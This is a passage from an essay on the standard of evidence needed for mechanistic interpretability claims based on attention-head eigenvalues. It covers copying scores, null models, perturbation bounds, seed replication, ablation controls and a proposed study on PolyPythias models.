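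We can conclude little about OV matrices from these results. In GPT-2, a head's copying behaviour was unrelated to any of Li's QK measures, and none of these studies tested whether OV eigenvalues predict what a head writes. The copying score has one advantage over the QK measures. A positive score always means that tokens raise their own logits on average, and neither the causal mask nor the low rank of the matrix forces the score to be positive.

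## What evidence should a mechanistic claim based on eigenvalues require?

If head 3 in layer 5 has a copying score of 0.9, as in the earlier example, the narrowest claim a researcher could make is that this head's matrix has that score for one set of weights. A broader claim is that the score stays high after fine-tuning or quantization. The researcher could also claim that networks trained the same way develop a head with a high score. A mechanistic claim is that the head copies. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends stating whether a claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and the tests a claim needs depend on which kind it is.

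| Test | One set of weights | After fine-tuning or quantization | Training recipe | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Numerical accuracy | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Null model | if the claim calls the eigenvalues unusual | if the claim calls the eigenvalues unusual | yes | yes |
| Perturbation radius | no | yes | no | no |
| Post-training changes | no | yes | no | if the claim covers altered versions |
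| Repeated seeds | no | no | yes | if the claim covers other networks |
| Causal intervention | no | no | no | yes |

Many claims belong in two columns. For example, "Models trained this way contain heads that copy" is a claim about both a training recipe and a computation, so it needs all the tests in both columns.

### Setting thresholds before looking

A researcher who sets a threshold after seeing the results can make almost any head pass. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, guarded against this by splitting the test questions into one set for developing methods, one for fixing the remaining choices, and one for a single final analysis. A failure in the final analysis did not justify trying another method.

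For eigenvalues, the sets should consist of networks. A researcher could use a few development networks to find the lowest copying score above which at least 95% of heads pass a behavioural test, then apply that threshold to new networks. The examples below assume a threshold of 0.8.

The behavioural test also needs a definition of copying. Here, a head copies a token if attending to it raises that token's logit more than the logits of similar tokens. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads in slightly larger models that copy a mixture of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words. Such a head might not raise the logit of the exact token it attends to, so it could fail a test for copying tokens but pass one for copying grammatical properties.

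### Invariance and numerical accuracy

To test invariance, a researcher applies a random symmetry to the weights, checks that the network's outputs stay the same, and recomputes the statistic. For a copying score, the symmetries should include a new basis inside the head, a rotation of the residual stream, a change of normalization gain with a compensating change in the weights, and a constant vector added to every token's unembedding. The plain token-to-token score changes under the last of these, so the mean of each column must be subtracted first. The researcher should report the largest change in the score over, say, 20 random symmetries. In theory this change is zero, so the threshold only has to allow for rounding error, and 10⁻⁸ is more than enough for well-conditioned matrices.

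To establish numerical accuracy, a researcher first has to show that the matrix is the right one. Li did this for QK matrices by rebuilding the attention scores of models with learned absolute positions, and the rebuilt scores matched the originals to within 10⁻⁴. The equivalent check for an OV matrix is to compare the vector it predicts with the vector the head writes when it attends to a token.

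The other part is to check the eigenvalues themselves. Let λ be a computed eigenvalue with a unit eigenvector x, and let r = Mx − λx be what is left over. Then

(M − rx\*)x = λx

so λ is an exact eigenvalue of a matrix that differs from M by only ‖r‖. To first order, the error in λ is at most ‖r‖ times its condition number. For the copying score, it is simpler to compare results from 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. A sensible rule is that the difference must be less than a tenth of the distance to the threshold. With a score of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.8, that is 0.01.

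### Null models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people while scanning its brain. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper reports a similar result for a BERT language model with random weights. A simple classifier could still predict the sentiment of film reviews from the model's activations with some success. A result can therefore be well above chance without reflecting anything the network has learned.

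A null model should remove the specific property in the claim and keep as much else as possible. In Eftekharizadeh's experiments, language models answered multiple-choice questions after reading a hint that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In one model, a direction in the activations predicted which option the hint had named, and editing the activations along it had a larger effect than editing along a random direction with similar geometry. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61–76% of the effect. Comparing only with the random direction would have made the result look much more specific than it was.

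For copying, the equivalent is to shuffle the output vocabulary, so that the row for "cat" might stand for "dog". This leaves every singular value of the token-to-token matrix unchanged, but the diagonal entries now measure how tokens affect the logits of other tokens. Swapping only tokens of similar frequency also tests whether the head simply raises the logits of common words, because such a head would keep its high score while a head that copies tokens would lose it.

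If k of B shuffled matrices score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1). With 20 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If researchers picked the head because it scored highest among 144 heads, they should compare its score with the highest of the 144 scores in each shuffle. Correcting each head's p-value separately for the 144 comparisons would require at least 2,879 shuffles to reach the same 5% threshold.

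Simulation is safer than relying on the earlier estimate that random scores for a 64-dimensional head have a standard deviation of about 0.02. That estimate assumes the matrix is about equally strong in all directions. If one direction dominates the embeddings, the matrix behaves almost as if it had a single eigenvalue, and even a random head can score close to 1 or −1.

### Perturbation radius and post-training changes

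The perturbation radius is the largest weight change that is guaranteed to leave a claim true. For the copying score it has a simple lower bound. Let the head's n-by-n core matrix have trace T, and let its singular values sum to S. A change of norm ε lowers the trace by at most nε and raises the sum of the singular values by at most nε. The eigenvalue magnitudes never sum to more than the singular values, so

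new score ≥ (T − nε) / (S + nε)

The score therefore stays at or above a threshold s for any change up to

ε = (T − sS) / (n(1 + s))

Suppose the head has 64 dimensions, a trace of 57.6, eigenvalue magnitudes that sum to 64 and singular values that sum to 68. Its score is 0.9, and the formula guarantees a score of at least 0.8 for changes up to 0.028. By the earlier estimates for an idealized copying head, rounding to 8 bits changes a core of this scale by about 0.005 and rounding to 4 bits by about 0.08. The guarantee therefore covers 8-bit rounding but not 4-bit rounding. The claim may still hold after 4-bit rounding, but the researcher has to measure the score to find out.

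One measurement is enough for ordinary rounding of a given model to a given format, because the same weights always round to the same values. Fine-tuning involves random choices, so each run is a separate observation. The researcher should report the score before and after each run, the relative size of the update, and the scores after random updates of the same size.

The claim fails if the score falls below the threshold in any version the claim covers. The behavioural test should accompany the score, because their results can disagree. If the head still copies after its score drops to 0.5, the score is no longer a sign of copying.

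### How many seeds are enough?

Suppose a finding fails in a fraction p of all training runs. The probability that it holds in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all successful | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Public models with this many runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | most language models |
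| 5 | 45% | |
| 10 | 26% | PolyPythias, at each size |
| 25 | 11% | MultiBERTs |
| 50 | 6% | most configurations of Bali and colleagues |
| 59 | 5% | |

Five successes in five runs are therefore compatible with a finding that fails in almost half of all runs. A single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate considerably. With nine successes in ten runs, the bound is 39%, and bringing it below 5% would take 93 runs with only one failure.

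The researcher must define success beforehand. For copying, success could mean that the network contains a head that passes the behavioural test and has a score above 0.8. Requiring the head to be in the same layer would test a different claim, and the seed-specific heads that Xu found suggest that this claim would often fail. The rule for excluding failed training runs should use the loss, never the eigenvalues.

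Measuring many heads in one network can't replace measuring several seeds. The heads share initial weights, data and a residual stream, and they adapt to each other during training. Suppose each network has twelve heads, and half of all seeds produce ten copying heads while the other half produce none. Someone who studies a single network could find ten copying heads and calculate a narrow confidence interval, yet the result would be wrong for half of all seeds.

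Testing several networks helps, but counting every head as a separate observation still exaggerates the evidence. If the scores of heads in the same network have a correlation ρ, then k networks with m heads each give about as much information as km/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent heads when estimating an average. With ten networks of 144 heads and a correlation of only 0.1, the 1,440 heads count as about 94. Li treated the network as the unit for this reason, and with seven models the lowest possible p-value was 0.029. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) used a larger sample of 180 small transformers and reports that removing attention shifted behaviour in opposite directions depending on which of two kinds of head a network contained.

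### Causal intervention

The usual causal test is to remove a head and measure how much the model's performance drops. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, used GPT-2 small to show that this test is easy to implement incorrectly. A natural approach is to set a slice of the attention block's output to zero, but W_O has already mixed the heads by then, so this removes a little of every head. The slice should instead be zeroed at the input to W_O. On a task in which the model had to complete a repeated sequence of four words, the two methods gave almost unrelated rankings of the 144 heads (correlation 0.06), and their top fives had no head in common.

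Huang measured the log-probability of the correct word, because accuracy was 99.5% and could stay high despite a large loss of confidence. Huang selected five heads using half of the 200 sequences and tested them on the other half. Removing a selected head lowered the log-probability by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.03 for random heads and 0.05 for other heads in the same layers. None of 1,000 control sets of either kind lowered it as much.

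The heads clearly mattered for the task, but Huang could not show that they mattered specifically for copying, because removing them also hurt performance on arithmetic. The evidence for a difference between the two tasks was only suggestive (p = 0.078), and it was weaker when Huang repeated the experiment with 500 sequences (p = 0.27).

Removal finds heads that a task depends on, which are not always the heads that perform the step in question. Four of the five heads it selected were in the first two layers, and none was among the three GPT-2 induction heads that Li studied, which are in layers 5 and 6. Early heads supply information that many later computations need, while other heads may compensate for a missing induction head.

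A mechanistic claim based on eigenvalues should be tested with an intervention that changes them. Multiplying a head's output weights by −1 reverses the sign of all its OV eigenvalues but leaves its singular values and attention pattern unchanged. If the head copies, this should make the model worse at predicting the next token when the head attends to the correct one. As a control, the researcher can rotate the head's output in a random direction, which should remove copying without turning it into suppression.

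For a fair comparison, reversing the head's output vector and rotating it randomly must change it by the same amount. Eftekharizadeh found that unequal changes weakened the only result in the study that had passed its control. Reversing a vector changes it by twice its length, while a random rotation in a high-dimensional space changes it by about 1.41 times its length. Multiplying by −0.41 instead of −1 makes the changes equal. The reported result should be how much more this multiplication lowers the log-probability of the correct token than the rotation does, measured on text not used to select the head. The average direct effect on a token's own logit is not informative, because it follows from the trace.

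If the head doesn't beat its controls, the researcher should conclude only that the mechanism is "not established", as Eftekharizadeh recommends. Another head may have compensated, or the text may not have needed copying.

Even when a head passes, the claim about it should list its assumptions. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers often report how well an explanation performs without stating what must be true for the evidence to rule out other explanations. The copying claim assumes that the residual stream at layer 5 still represents tokens roughly as the embedding does, and that later layers do not reverse the effect of the head's output before it reaches the unembedding.

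### Must a finding recur in other networks?

Trott considers the objection that interpretability research only describes individual networks. He accepts that generalization wouldn't matter if that were so, but replies that most of the field aims for general findings. He also quotes Olah and colleagues, who wrote in 2020 that if networks mostly didn't share mechanisms, researchers would have to "focus on a handful of models of particular societal importance". On this view, an explanation of a widely used model is valuable even if it applies to no other model.

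*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability methods must find the same mechanisms across runs, because otherwise their findings may reflect noise. *Position* (2025) similarly argues that sparse autoencoders, which learn a list of features from a network's activations, should learn consistent features across runs. It reports that with suitable design choices, the features from independent runs can reach an agreement of 0.80, where 1 is perfect.

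Disagreement between runs depends largely on what is rerun. *Position* retrains the autoencoder but keeps the language model fixed, so any disagreement comes from the method. Eigenvalues pass this test trivially, because the same weights always give the same eigenvalues. Retraining the language model may change the result because the first finding was a coincidence or because the new network works differently.

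Someone who wants to repair a faulty head in a deployed model only needs the explanation to be true of that model, and can test it by intervening on the model, so it is reasonable not to require recurrence. Requiring recurrence is more justified when there is no causal test and the researcher picked the pattern from many candidates.

Even then, recurrence is stronger evidence for a mechanism than non-recurrence is against it. Suppose real mechanisms recur in 60% of retrained networks and coincidences in 5%, and a finding starts with a 50% chance of being real. That probability rises to 92% if the finding recurs in one new network, but falls only to 30% if it doesn't. Non-recurrence would be decisive only if real mechanisms almost always recurred. Recurrence also can't rule out a pattern that the architecture forces on every network, so the null model is still necessary.

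A recurrence test should check whether the function recurs before checking whether the eigenvalues do. Trott argues that a shared function is probably the only strictly necessary condition for saying that two circuits do the same thing. If copying recurs in every seed but high copying scores do not, then networks can copy without a high score. The score may still describe how one of them copies.

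Trott also considers the objection that automated tools could analyse each new model, so nobody would need to generalize from one model to another. This objection applies well to eigenvalues, which take little computation, but less well to mechanistic claims, because each new model would need its own causal tests.

### When to use something other than eigenvalues

| Question | Suitable quantity |
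|---|---|
| Which directions does a map preserve, or what happens after many repetitions? | eigenvalues and eigenvectors |
| What does a head respond to, and what does it write? | singular vectors |
| Do tokens raise their own logits on average? | trace |
| How much of a matrix do its eigenvalues leave out? | Schur form |
| How small a change could reverse a sign or cause instability? | pseudospectrum |

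Singular vectors usually suit QK matrices better than eigenvectors do, because a QK matrix compares two vectors rather than mapping one to another. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, trained a small model with 20 features and one attention head. The head had to attend when one feature was present in the query and another in the key, and its top pair of singular vectors aligned with those two features. In a larger version with 20 such feature pairs, every pair aligned with a pair of singular vectors.

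Their theorem also shows when alignment fails. If a head must detect only the query feature x, its top singular vector on that side is proportional to Σ⁻¹x, where Σ is the sum of every query feature's outer product with itself. Suppose there are two features at 45 degrees, (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), and the head must respond only to (1, 0). The singular vector is then proportional to (1, −1), which is 45 degrees from the feature the head must detect and perpendicular to the one it must ignore. Alignment is exact when x is an eigenvector of Σ, as it always is if the features are spread evenly in all directions.

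In real models the true features are unknown, so Franco and colleagues tested whether a few singular vectors account for most of an attention score, as they should if singular vectors align with features. They found evidence of this in GPT-2 and Pythia.

Singular values alone are weaker evidence of function. Mechanistic Validity's *B01 — SVD / Spectral Analysis*, a guide to testing claims about circuits, suggests that a head with a single operation, such as copying, will have one or two dominant singular values. But a head that copies every token equally well has equal singular values, so this rule would miss it. The guide rightly adds that singular values can't show whether the model needs a head for a task.

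The trace is best for following an average effect through many versions of a network, because it changes smoothly even where eigenvalues meet and become complex. Olsson and colleagues plotted the trace of a QK term for every head during training, alongside behavioural scores and the effects of removing heads. The Schur form is useful for reporting non-normality, but only the total size of its off-diagonal part is safe to compare, because the individual entries depend on the order of the eigenvalues.

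### What a spectral margin does not show

Matthias Buehlmaier's *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* states the limits of its eigenvalue result well. He studied small transformers that apply the same block repeatedly, keeping a fixed fraction of the old state each time. When the state settles, the Jacobian of one pass determines whether small disturbances die out. The spectral margin is 1 minus the Jacobian's largest eigenvalue magnitude, and a positive margin means that the disturbances eventually die out.

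A disturbance can grow before it fades even when every eigenvalue has magnitude below 1. With 30% of the old state kept, nine of ten random networks settled. Their largest eigenvalue magnitude averaged 0.84, but their largest singular value averaged 1.88, so a disturbance could nearly double in one pass. Buehlmaier gives the example of a matrix with rows (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.9). Both eigenvalues are 0.9, yet repeated multiplication can make a disturbance about 19 times as large before it fades.

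Buehlmaier also warns that the margin doesn't show how small a weight change could cause instability, and that finding this out requires the pseudospectrum. In the same matrix, changing the lower-left entry from 0 to c moves the eigenvalues to 0.9 ± √(5c). Setting c to 0.002 moves one of them to 1, although the margin was 0.1.

A larger margin also does not imply better answers. Buehlmaier trained a network to carry a symbol across several positions in eight passes. Training reduced the largest eigenvalue magnitude from 0.84 to 0.72, which widened the margin. The network was always right after eight passes, but its accuracy was 42% after ten passes and no better than chance from twelve onwards. The network used a temporary state to solve the task, and by the time that state settled, the network could no longer give the answer.

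He also lists which results he repeated with other seeds. Networks that learned what fraction of the state to keep solved the task in five of five runs, and networks that kept none of the state solved it in nine of ten. By the arithmetic above, the upper bounds on their failure rates are 45% and 39%.

### A feasible study

Public models would make it possible to compare directly how much eigenvalues change between seeds, after fine-tuning and after rounding. The main set would be the PolyPythias of van der Wal and colleagues. The 14- and 31-million-parameter models would be used to set thresholds, leaving 30 networks at the three larger sizes for the test. The main count would include the two runs with loss spikes, and a second analysis would exclude them. Fifty attention-only networks from Bali and colleagues would form a separate set, in which the copying score has better support.

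The study would proceed as follows:

1. Fold the normalization gains into the weights, centre the matrices, and compute the OV and QK eigenvalues of every head in 64-bit arithmetic. For QK, use both the static matrix and the matrix at a distance of one token.
2. Select copying, induction and previous-token heads by behaviour, using half of the test sequences and keeping the other half for the causal tests.
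3. Match heads between seeds. For OV eigenvalues, match by attention patterns. For QK eigenvalues, match by the token-to-token OV matrices, to avoid circularity.
4. Round the weights of each network to 8, 6, 5, 4 and 3 bits, with one scale per group of 128 weights.
5. Fine-tune each of the ten 160-million-parameter networks on the same two datasets, and compare the results with random updates of the same size. Repeat the comparison on public pairs of larger models.
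6. Retrain one of the smallest networks several times with the same seed, to measure how much numerical differences contribute.
7. Reverse the output weights of the selected heads in every network and compare the damage with that from random rotations of equal size.

The main result would be the typical difference in copying score between corresponding heads, measured the same way for every kind of change. Unrelated heads, matched by the same procedure, would show how large the difference could be. For QK matrices, the comparison could use the imaginary share instead of the copying score. Each network would count once, however many heads it has.

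The computation required is modest. The ten 410-million-parameter networks contain 3,840 heads, and each head needs the eigenvalues of only a few small matrices. Huang's procedure for GPT-2 small, including removing all 144 heads, took about 200 seconds on an ordinary computer without a graphics card. Fine-tuning would take longer, but the networks are small.

If all ten seeds of one size contained a copying head with a score above 0.8, the upper bound on the failure rate at that size would be 26%. If all 30 networks did, the bound would be about 10%, assuming the failure rate doesn't depend on size. If all 50 attention-only networks did, the bound for their configuration would be 6%.

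A disagreement between eigenvalues and behaviour would be the most informative outcome. If every seed produced heads that copy equally well but whose scores differed as much as those of unrelated heads, a high score would describe only how a particular network copies. If the scores agreed between seeds but reversing the eigenvalues did no more damage than a random rotation, the score would be a reproducible label, but its causal role would not be established.
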